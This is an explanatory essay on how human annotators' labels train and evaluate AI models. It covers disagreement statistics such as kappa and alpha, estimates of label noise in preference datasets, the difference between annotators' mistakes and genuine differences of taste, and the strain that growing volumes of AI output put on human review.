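# Annotator disagreement, label noise and the limits of human oversight of AI

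## How human judgement is used to train and oversee AI, and how it goes wrong

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, starts out predicting the next word of a text. To make it answer questions well, its developers rely on people called annotators, who read its answers and record which ones are good. Annotators judge items for pay or as part of a job, and range from crowd workers doing small online tasks to practising lawyers. An item is one thing to judge, such as an answer, a pair of answers or a research proposal, and a label is one annotator's recorded judgement of one item. Many items have a true answer, which is the label they should get. An annotator's accuracy is the share of their labels that match the true answer.

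Developers use labels to train models, to score finished models, and to check AI judges, which are language models that give labels in place of a person.

### From one label to a trained model

Suppose a user asks how to remove duplicates from a list in Python without changing the order of the remaining entries. The model writes two answers. Answer A converts the list to a set and back in one line, which removes the duplicates but can change the order. Answer B uses a dictionary, which keeps the order, and adds two sentences of explanation. An annotator reads both and clicks on B. The question, the two answers and the annotator's choice make up a preference pair. Most of the methods in the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) take only the comparison as input, so the annotator's reasons for choosing B are usually not used.

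The developers then use many thousands of such pairs to train a reward model, a second model that reads a question with one answer and returns a score. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the annotators' choices under a simple formula, given here as in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025):

P(B preferred to A) = σ(r_B − r_A)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any difference between them into a probability. If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that an annotator picks B is 50%. It rises to 73% if B is one point ahead and 88% if B is two points ahead. The annotator's click on B raises B's score a little and lowers A's.

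The language model then answers other questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The annotator never sees these later answers. If the annotator had chosen A because it was shorter, the reward model would have been trained to score neat code that fails slightly higher, and the language model could then favour such code when answering questions that nobody labelled. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, but they still rely on the annotator's choices.

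Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, write that this pipeline assumes that the annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that aggregation (combining several labels into one answer) recovers the truth when annotators disagree. Outsiders can rarely test these assumptions on a commercial model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that companies keep the work closed, so nobody outside can measure whether a model behaves as the instructions to its annotators specified.

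### Scoring models and checking AI judges

Labels used to score a model change what people believe about it but not the model itself. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark shows how much expert time such labels can take. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, collected tasks from 44 occupations, each taking a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of them, experts in the occupation compared the models' work with a professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. With three attempts per task and three graders per attempt, scoring one model takes 1,980 comparisons, or roughly 2,000 hours of expert time. The experts rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in that test, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of cases.

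Since few teams can afford this for every new model, OpenAI also trained an AI judge to make the same comparisons. The researchers still needed human labels to test it. The AI judge agreed with the experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (71%).

Agreement is much higher on narrower questions. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents on professional tasks, had its AI judge and its human raters decide whether work passed or failed on one specific criterion at a time. The judge matched people on 96.2% of verdicts, and people matched each other on 99.8%. The difference in questions probably explains much of the gap between the two benchmarks, since people have less room to disagree about whether a spreadsheet includes the tax column than about which of two reports is better.

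### Three reasons why labels differ

If a team needs 10,000 pairs of answers to programming questions compared, and its annotators are right 80% of the time, collecting one label per pair will produce about 2,000 wrong labels. Wrong labels are called label noise, and the noise rate here is 20%. Whether the team can remove these errors by paying for more labels depends on how the errors arose.

Some of the wrong labels will be slips, as when an annotator near the end of a shift mixes up which answer was on the left and clicks the wrong one. These errors are random. Annotators make them independently, so a colleague is unlikely to make the same one on the same pair. If all the errors are random, the team can ask three people about each pair and go with the majority. When each annotator is right 80% of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%, which cuts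 the number of wrong labels from 2,000 to 1,040. Asking more people about each pair reduces it further.

Other mistakes are systematic errors, which annotators share, so averaging their labels does not remove them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science* gives the example of judges who cannot tell from reading a piece of code whether it will run. If the broken answer is also the longer and more confident one, most of them may pick it. The workshop paper *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* traces a known fault of reward models to systematic error. The models often give more weight to an answer's length, or to its agreement with the user, than to whether it is correct.

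If every annotator gets the same 2,000 of the team's pairs wrong and the other 8,000 right, accuracy is still 80%, whether the team collects one label per pair, three or three hundred. Worse, the annotators agree on every pair, so the team can't tell from the labels that anything is wrong. In practice, a mixture of shared errors and random slips is more likely. If everyone gets the same 1,000 pairs wrong, and slips lead to another 1,000 wrong labels among the remaining 9,000 pairs, collecting three labels per pair reduces the total number of wrong answers from 2,000 to about 1,310, but no number of labels can reduce it below 1,000.

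Annotators can also disagree about a pair of answers without anyone being mistaken. Suppose both answers work, but one is three lines of code and the other walks a beginner through each step. An experienced programmer might prefer the short one and a student the long one. This is called label variation, and it occurs when an item is ambiguous or annotators value different things. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar point about the word "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and another as actionable. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) recounts that researchers who work on language data used to count such differences as measurement error, but that the field has since challenged this view.

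With label variation, a majority vote overrules the minority without correcting any errors. Collecting more labels still gives a better estimate of how people split. If 60% of all possible annotators would prefer the short answer, the standard error of the estimated share is about 15 percentage points with ten labels and about 5 with a hundred.

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, disagreement is mostly random error when annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views about it, and use an interface that does not distort their answers. They think many comparisons with a clear difference in quality meet these conditions. *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (Messer, 2024) gives some reason to doubt that programming meets them, even though code either runs or does not. In the study, 28 people each graded 40 introductory Java assignments.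 On correctness alone, their agreement averaged 0.2 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Many graders also gave a different grade when they saw the same assignment again. Grading is harder than picking the better of two answers, so the result does not apply directly to the team's 10,000 pairs, but it suggests that people do not reliably find the correct answer just because one exists.

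### Why human judgement runs short

Collecting more labels can be expensive, even where they would help. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a survey by the job board AITraining.jobs of its own listings, shows that median advertised pay for software work in December 2026 ranged from $30 to $110 an hour, depending on the platform. If the team's annotators need ten minutes per pair, one label for each of the 10,000 pairs takes about 1,670 hours and costs between $50,000 and $183,000. Collecting three labels per pair triples both the time and the cost. If each pair takes an hour, as in GDPval, one label per pair costs between $300,000 and $1.1 million.

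Meanwhile, the amount of work to judge is growing. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, most of it written by its model Claude. The company warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to check those lines, and it expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up. The code-hosting site GitHub processed about a billion code changes in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

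Human review does not seem to have kept pace with the amount of code being written. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied open-source AI projects between early 2024 and mid-2026. The median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%, while human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate on changes with traceable AI use and to 46% on the rest. The drop suggests thinner review but does not measure it directly, since better code might also attract fewer comments.

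Each item can also take longer to check. A model produces a derivation or a data analysis within moments, but a person deciding whether to trust it may have to read the original sources, reproduce the result or run an experiment. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) observes that this work takes time even when the output turns out to be sound.

Fewer people can check AI output when the task requires expertise. Almost anyone can say which of two jokes is funnier, but judging a legal brief takes a lawyer. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters now advertise up to $400 an hour for attorneys to teach and grade models. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language report on this labour market, describes AI companies paying professionals to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields, because ratings alone had produced chatbots that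 sounded clever but were still unreliable. Mercor, a firm that recruits such professionals, says about 30,000 people work on its platform each week.

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for both the problem of supervising AI under these conditions and the methods meant to help people supervise AI whose work they cannot assess unaided. Bodkin and colleagues quote two definitions that emphasise different difficulties. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues were concerned with making good use of limited human oversight, while in 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues wrote about supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. More money can at least partly relieve a shortage of reviewers' time, but if the people available cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, hiring more of them reproduces the systematic error. Bodkin and colleagues expect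 the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before experts become unable to understand it. They know of no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight method in production.

### How much of the data is wrong

Published estimates of the noise rate in preference data range from under 2% to nearly 50%. A common reference point is *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which gathered figures from earlier work and put the typical rate at 20 to 40%. It lists rates of 19 to 37% for human annotators, about 15 to 42% for language models acting as annotators, and about 21 to 37% for reward models. A team whose labels are 80% accurate has a noise rate of 20%, which is at the low end of the typical range.

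More recently, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated the rate for five public datasets:

| Dataset | Who gave the labels | Estimated noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

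The table doesn't show that HelpSteer's annotators were ten times as careful as those of HH-RLHF, because no person checked the labels against a true answer. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, which flags a label when a trained model's predictions contradict it, so the "truth" in the table is a model's prediction. The format of the data probably matters too. HelpSteer's annotators rated each answer separately, whereas HH-RLHF consists of pairs. Pan and colleagues work with single answers, and apparently marked each one as a winner or a loser, since their 321,600 samples from HH-RLHF are about twice the 161,000 training pairs that Gao and colleagues give for that dataset. A good answer that lost to a slightly better one would then look mislabelled, even though the annotator had made no mistake.

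The older figures have a similar weakness. Gao and colleagues define noise as disagreement with a ground truth, such as the preferences of experts in the field, but experts also disagree with each other. In GDPval, experts judging work from their own occupation gave matching verdicts 71% of the time. Taking one expert's verdicts as the truth therefore gives another expert a noise rate of 29%, within the 20 to 40% range. The team's 80% may have the same weakness. Running the code would give a true answer for pairs in which one answer works and the other fails, but not for pairs in which both work.

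## Measuring how often annotators agree, and what that says about accuracy

Before paying for 10,000 labels, the programming team can run a pilot to find out how good its annotators are. It has no answer key, so it asks several annotators to label the same pairs without seeing each other's choices. Suppose two of them, Ana and Ben, compare the same 200 pairs. Two weeks later, each gets 50 of those pairs again, with the left and right answers swapped.

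Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, advise teams to examine the disagreements from a pilot before the main job starts. Some come from unclear instructions or a badly designed task, which the team can easily fix at this stage.

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement, written p_o, is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Ana and Ben choose the same answer for 136 of the 200 pairs, so their agreement is 68%. That sounds decent until one remembers that two people flipping coins would agree on about half the pairs. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

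κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each annotator used each label at their actual rate but ignored the items. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance. If Ana and Ben each choose answer A half the time, p_e is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is 0.18/0.5 = 0.36.

Now suppose the team also asks whether the code in one of the answers runs, and each annotator says yes 90% of the time. They agree on 170 of the 200 items, or 85%. But chance agreement is now 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, so kappa is only 0.03/0.18 = 0.17. Each annotator says no to 20 items, but only 5 items get a no from both, so Ana and Ben mostly disagree about which code fails.

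Kraus and Kroll found a more extreme case when they compared two programs meant to block controversial questions. The programs agreed on 87% of 7,795 questions, but their kappa was only 0.09. One flagged 87 questions and the other 1,052, and they had only 64 in common.

Cohen's kappa works for two annotators who label all the same items. In larger jobs each annotator usually sees only some of the items, and researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha instead:

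α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement that would result from shuffling all the labels at random among the items. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. On a rating scale, it can also count 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5.

For Ana and Ben, alpha is 0.36 on the first question and 0.17 on the second, the same as kappa. When two annotators sort every item into unordered categories, the two statistics are only roughly equivalent, though *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these statistics, calls them equivalent. They differ greatly when the annotators use a label at very different rates, because alpha counts the difference between those rates as disagreement, whereas kappa takes the rates as given. For Kraus and Kroll's two programs, alpha would be 0.04, less than half of kappa.

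### From agreement to accuracy

What the team really wants to know is how often its annotators are right. Suppose that every pair has a true answer, that Ana and Ben are each right with probability p, and that their errors are independent. With only two answers to choose from, they agree if both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68

Solving for p gives p = (1 ± √(2 × 0.68 − 1))/2, which is 80% or 20%. The team can probably dismiss 20%, since it would mean that Ana and Ben usually pick the worse answer.

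An agreement rate of 68% implies about the same average accuracy whether or not the two are equally accurate. If Ana is right 95% of the time and Ben 70%, they also agree on 68% of pairs, and their average accuracy is 82.5%. As long as both do better than chance and their errors are independent, the average must be between 80% and 84%.

The assumption of independence matters far more. Without it, 68% agreement is compatible with any average accuracy from 16% to 84%. Ana and Ben disagree on 64 pairs, and exactly one of them is right on each, which gives 64 correct labels. On the 136 pairs where they agree, they could both be right every time or both be wrong every time, so between 64 and 336 of their 400 labels are correct.

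More agreement makes this range wider. If Ana and Ben agreed on every pair, their accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%. Disagreement, however, proves that somebody is wrong, provided there is a true answer. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) starts from this difference in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*. He argues that researchers who build an answer key from experts' labels should state what accuracy the experts' disagreements allow. His example is MT-Bench, a benchmark for which experts compared chatbot answers and agreed about 80% of the time. If those comparisons have true answers, the experts' average accuracy is at most about 90%, and the agreement rate alone gives no reason to think it is close to that.

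An accuracy of 16% is far-fetched, but less extreme cases are plausible. Suppose four in five annotators choose the right answer on three quarters of the pairs, and four in five choose the same wrong answer on the remaining quarter. Any two annotators still agree 68% of the time on both kinds of pair, but their accuracy is 65%, compared with 80% if four in five were right on every pair. A majority of three annotators is right on about 70% of the pairs instead of 89.6%, and adding more annotators can't raise that above 75%. The team would see the same agreement and the same kappa in both cases, even though buying more labels helps much less when most annotators make the same mistakes.

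In a third situation, both answers in every pair work, so nobody is wrong. If 80% of annotators prefer the same answer in each pair, agreement is again 68%. The 80% is then the size of the majority, but researchers who treat the majority's choice as the truth will still report it as accuracy. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) applies the same reasoning to doctors. If 60% of doctors support the majority finding on each case, a typical doctor will match the majority on about 60 cases in 100, and any doctor, however competent, is very unlikely to score above 90.

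To find out which situation it is in, the team needs evidence from outside the labels. It could run the code, compare some labels with answers it already knows, or have someone with more time and skill check a sample. This is fairly easy for short Python functions but much harder for a research proposal, where the person checking may be misled by the same things as the annotators. Methods for combining labels, estimating noise rates and testing AI judges all need either this kind of evidence or an assumption in its place.

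### Agreement in published data

Many published preference datasets give only the combined label for each pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels for two large datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For MultiPref, four annotators compared each of 10,000 pairs and recorded a tie, a slight preference or a significant one. For HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both answers in each of 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and the difference between the scores counts as the preference. The paper measures agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which treats a two-step disagreement on a scale as four times as serious as a one-step disagreement. It was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

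The formula above cannot convert these figures into accuracy, because the annotators had more than two options and, as Zhang and colleagues found, mostly differed in taste or interpretation. The HelpSteer2 figure also includes about 2,000 pairs with high disagreement that its makers removed before releasing the dataset, so agreement among the same annotators would probably be higher on the released version.

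Newer data look similar. For *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three annotators each chose among four options. All three agreed on 39% of the samples, two agreed on 53%, and all three chose differently on 8%, so any two annotators agreed 57% of the time on average. The paper calls this a high level of consistency because random guessing would produce unanimous labels only 6% of the time. But anyone who reads the answers should beat random guessing. Correcting the 57% for chance agreement, assuming guesses spread evenly over the four options, gives about 0.42 on the same scale as kappa.

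Experts do somewhat better, at least on some tasks. They agreed 80% of the time on MT-Bench and 71% on GDPval. *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026) had one expert and two trained raters judge how relevant engineering documents were to a search, on a scale of 0 to 2. Each pair agreed on 73 to 77% of items, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.40.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers put the question. For *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged aesthetic quality both by comparing pairs and by giving scores from 1 to 5. Each expert's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared pairs, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave scores. Some of them used the scale very differently. One gave a 1 or a 5 only 10% of the time, another 81%. (Correlations with a group tend to be higher than those between two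 individuals, because averaging removes some of the individuals' slips, so these figures look better than they would for two experts side by side.)

### Is there such a thing as a good kappa?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for developers, says that a kappa above 0.6 is generally acceptable and one above 0.8 is strong. Neither MultiPref nor HelpSteer2 would meet these cut-offs. Cut-offs like these go back to a 1977 paper by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who offered no evidence for theirs. James cites several later researchers who find fixed thresholds too rigid for complex or subjective tasks.

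Kappa depends on the mix of items as well as on the annotators. If two annotators are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, and the true answers split evenly between yes and no, their kappa is 0.36. If 90% of the true answers are yes, they still agree on 68% of items, but chance agreement rises from 50% to 62% and kappa falls to 0.17. Something similar seems to have happened with the engineering documents, where one pair of raters agreed on 76.7% of items and had a kappa of 0.51, while another agreed on 77.2% and had a kappa of 0.36.

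Kraus and Kroll advise against using percent agreement at all, but *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in AI judges, also reports raw agreement because chance-corrected statistics are known to be unreliable when one label dominates. Its three trained annotators all agreed on 81% of items. Which measure is better depends on whether the rare label matters. If the team wants to catch code that fails, 85% agreement is misleading and a kappa of 0.17 is a fair warning. Publishing both figures, along with how often each annotator used each label, would let readers decide for themselves.

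A kappa threshold also doesn't account for how many labels the team plans to combine for each item. On a balanced two-way choice with independent errors, a kappa of 0.6 requires annotators who are right 89% of the time. Three annotators who are each right 80% of the time have a kappa of only 0.36, but their majority vote is right slightly more often than a single 89% annotator. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) concludes that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good data.

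Kraus and Kroll retell a story that shows why agreement does not guarantee accuracy. Researchers at UCLA, sorting television programmes by how violent they were, concentrated on getting their annotators to agree. The annotators did agree, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. A team that has to reach an agreement score of 0.6 can do so by writing stricter rules, even if those rules no longer describe what it wanted to measure.

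Small pilots also give imprecise estimates. With 200 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around Ana and Ben's agreement runs from about 62% to 74%. That corresponds to a kappa between 0.23 and 0.49 and, if their errors are independent, an accuracy between 74% and 85%. James recommends reporting such intervals. Without one, it makes little sense to say that a kappa of 0.36 misses a cut-off of 0.4.

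A low agreement value can still be a problem, and it is a good reason to read the disagreements and find out what caused them. The minimum value a team should require depends on how it will use the labels, so no general table can supply it.

### Asking the same person twice

Agreement between Ana and Ben does not show whether they hold different views or simply click carelessly. The repeated pairs help with this. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide the error in a label into three parts:

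error = β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

β_j comes from the difficulty of item j, ρ_i from the lasting tendencies of annotator i, and σ_ijt from whatever affects that annotator on occasion t, such as tiredness. They illustrate the difference with people checking factual claims. Someone who knows little about medicine may twice reject the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. Someone who gets distracted may accept that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, and later reject it. Asking again exposes the second kind of error but not the first.

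Suppose Ana and Ben each give the same answer as before on 90 of their 100 repeated pairs. If all their errors were momentary slips, they would repeat their own answers only 68% of the time, as often as they agree with each other. At 90%, each departs from their usual choice about 5% of the time. Even if they never slipped, they would agree with each other on only about 72.5% of pairs. Most of their disagreement therefore comes from stable differences, so the team would gain more from asking new people than from asking Ana again, though how much more depends on whether the new people share her mistakes.

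The calculation assumes that Ana and Ben don't remember their first choices, which is why there is a two-week gap. Swapping which answer appears on the left also reveals anyone who tends to click on that side.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used both precautions when its annotators rated pairs of model responses on a five-point scale. Every repeated rating fell within one point of the original, while correlations between different annotators ranged from 0.45 to 0.69. This suggests that the annotators differed from each other in stable ways, but two ratings picked at random from the scale would also fall within one point of each other 52% of the time.

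A person can also be consistent on one part of a task and not on another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment did in the story, then did it again months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. The study had only one reader, so it shows only that this can happen.

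Some researchers repeat questions to decide whose labels to trust. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of how people want robots to behave, had participants judge the same 20 scenarios twice and gave more weight to those who answered consistently. This was meant to reduce noise without penalising people for unusual preferences, as weighting by agreement with the group would.

The choice can change the results a good deal. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Some of those reversals may reflect having fewer annotators left, but they fit an old finding from opinion research, which Ghafouri and colleagues trace to the political scientist Philip Converse. He reported in 1964 that many people, when asked the same political question months apart, gave answers so unstable that they probably had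 no opinion on it.

An annotator's consistency is weaker evidence of accuracy than inconsistency is of error. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always reads "helpful" differently from the team will still give the same labels twice.

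## Telling mistakes apart from ambiguity and real differences of opinion

Ana and Ben chose different answers for 64 of their 200 pairs, and the repeated pairs suggest that most of these differences are stable. The team still doesn't know what causes them. Ana may have missed a bug in the answer she chose, or she may have read the user's question differently from Ben. She may also prefer short answers. The team should discard her label if she missed a bug, but if she prefers short answers, they can learn something from her label about the people who will use the model.

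### How disagreement came to count as information

In a 2015 article on the "myths" of human annotation, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty treated disagreement as a signal. Their Crowd Truth method records how the labels for each item are distributed instead of choosing one as correct, and it allows for differences in annotators' expertise, according to *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025).

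Many of the measurements since then come from natural language inference (NLI), a task that appears to have right answers. Annotators read a premise and decide whether a second sentence must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). In 2019 Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski had 50 people judge nearly 500 such items on a sliding scale. The disagreement persisted, as Choi (2026) summarizes the result in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*. The extra labels should have settled each item if people had only been making random errors around one true answer.

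Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items and called the dataset ChaosNLI. About two thirds of the items came from two older NLI datasets, and the original five annotators had split three to two on all of these. The most common new label differed from the old majority label on 25% of the items from one dataset and 32% from the other. Sampling error in panels of five could explain this on its own. If 70% of all annotators favour one of two labels, a panel that splits three to two will favour the other label 30% of the time.

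Two of the items show how collecting 100 labels per item can help separate mistakes from real disagreement. In one, a person is gliding with a huge parachute, and annotators had to say whether that person is "falling to safety". Fifty said entailment and fifty said neutral. In the other, a woman is sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and annotators had to say whether she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators had said entailment, but 93 of the new labels were neutral and 7 were entailment. Annotators were right about 92% of the time on test items with an obvious answer, so mistakes could explain 7 stray labels in 100 but not an even split. An 80–20 split would be harder to interpret, because the 20 annotators could have read the item differently or found it hard.

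*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) gave the phenomenon the name most researchers now use. The position paper, which reported no new measurements, argued that variation affects how researchers collect data, train models and evaluate them. It also listed public datasets that include every annotator's label.

Gruber and colleagues think some later work went too far by treating all variation as meaningful, even though annotators can both make mistakes and legitimately disagree on the same item. They also point out a circular argument in which researchers conclude from disagreement that a task is subjective, then treat the disagreement as opinion because the task is subjective.

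Contested items don't seem to be easy to recognise. Choi found that negation, quantifiers and similar grammatical features explain only a few percent of the variation in disagreement across ChaosNLI's NLI items. Annotators' confidence is not a reliable guide either. In a study by Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), *In the Eye of the Beholder*, five people judged 225 sentences against a photo's caption and later against the photo itself. On a six-point scale, their average confidence was about 5.4 when they were unanimous and still about 4.7 when they split three to two. The extra information in the photos didn't reduce disagreement overall. Disagreement fell for 63 items and rose for 85, although the researchers had deliberately included many items whose photos were likely to change the answer.

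### Why annotators prefer different answers

Preference pairs leave more room for taste than NLI does. Zhang and colleagues obtained individual annotators' labels for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and looked for pairs on which annotators preferred opposite answers, at least one of them strongly. They found such diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

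To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then independently applied the list to another 50 pairs from each dataset, with moderate agreement.

| Cause of disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
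| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in nonsense verse | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How technical an explanation of Schrödinger's cat should be | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
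| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to help design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | How to turn down a question that rests on a prejudice | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | A mathematical answer that uses the wrong algorithm | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the percentages in each column add up to more than 160%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influence over 75% of disagreements, and that most disagreement therefore reflects individual taste rather than annotator error.

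The list shows many things annotators can have different tastes about, but it is weak evidence of how often they make mistakes. The "errors" in the last row are errors in the models' answers, which annotators may overlook or judge more or less harshly. No row covers an annotator who misread the question or clicked on the wrong side, and someone who reads the pair afterwards could hardly detect this. If Ana clicks on the wrong answer, a researcher will still see that one answer is longer and may attribute the disagreement to length.

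Slips could also produce a lot of disagreement. If every MultiPref pair had a better answer and each of its four annotators independently chose the worse one 12% of the time, they would disagree on about 40% of pairs. This calculation ignores ties and the strength of preferences, and 12% would be a high slip rate for careful annotators. But the 39% figure alone isn't enough to rule out slips as the explanation.

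### Labels with no settled opinion behind them

Zhang and colleagues compared different people's labels for the same pair. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at whether one person's labels are consistent with each other. They suspect that many labels do not express a stable opinion, and they divide labels into four categories, each with its own test.

A non-attitude is a response from someone who has no preference but has to choose an answer. Researchers can detect non-attitudes by repeating the item later. In PRISM, a dataset of scores for chatbot replies, one annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

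A constructed preference is one the annotator forms on the spot from whatever stands out. It may change if the team rewords the item without changing its meaning. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but gave 0 to a reworded request for essentially the same thing.

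A measurement artifact arises when something goes wrong with the task, for example when an annotator misunderstands it or stops reading. To detect these artifacts, a team can swap the order of the answers and check how annotators score obvious failures. One PRISM annotator scored a reply that only repeated the user's words at 91 on one occasion and 50 on another.

Genuine preferences should pass all these tests and be consistent with the annotator's answers to related items, but they can still be somewhat unsettled. One annotator, for example, gave a score of 63 and later 85 to a reply that agreed with the user's statement about people who lead insurrections.

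Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which someone's score for an identical reply changed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference. Because they looked only at scores that had changed, these numbers don't show what share of all preference labels come from people with no opinion. The classification also relied on their own judgement. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes because they couldn't imagine what preference anyone might have about them, but carelessness would produce the same scores.

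The rewording test is more informative. On three pairs of PluriHarms requests with equivalent meanings, 71% of the ratings moved by at most 15 points and 17% moved by more than 30. Large individual changes do not always affect the average. Between two versions of a question about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3 because the changes mostly cancelled out, as random errors do. For the two reactor requests, a similar share of annotators made large changes (24%), but the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. Adding annotators would not remove that difference, because the wording pushed people in the same direction.

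The finding that 18.6% of majority harm verdicts changed after the removal of inconsistent annotators relies on a different measure, which is harder to interpret:

inconsistency = variance of an annotator's ratings within one theme / variance expected if the annotator's ratings were grouped at random

But requests on the same theme can deserve different ratings. For example, an annotator who gives 10 to a question about drug laws and 95 to a request for a drug recipe is making a sensible distinction, but gets a higher inconsistency score than someone who gives both requests 95. This might partly explain why the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points higher on average.

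It is also unclear what the 18.6% counts. An appendix reports a simulation in which panels of five voted on each request. Panels of consistent annotators reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all annotators on 17 requests, and panels of inconsistent annotators did so on 11. The 18.6% may combine the two, which would fit a dataset of about 150 requests. In that case, consistent annotators changed only about 11% of verdicts. Either way, the result shows that harm verdicts depend on who votes, but it is much weaker evidence that the people whose votes Ghafouri and colleagues removed had no opinion.

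An annotator's judgement may also shift with working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a framework for auditing preference data for such shifts. They suggest that people who spend long periods under strain, perhaps reading about abuse or self-harm, may start to favour answers that offer immediate comfort. If this affects a fraction f of the labels and raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the share of labels for that answer becomes:

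p = p₀ + fδ

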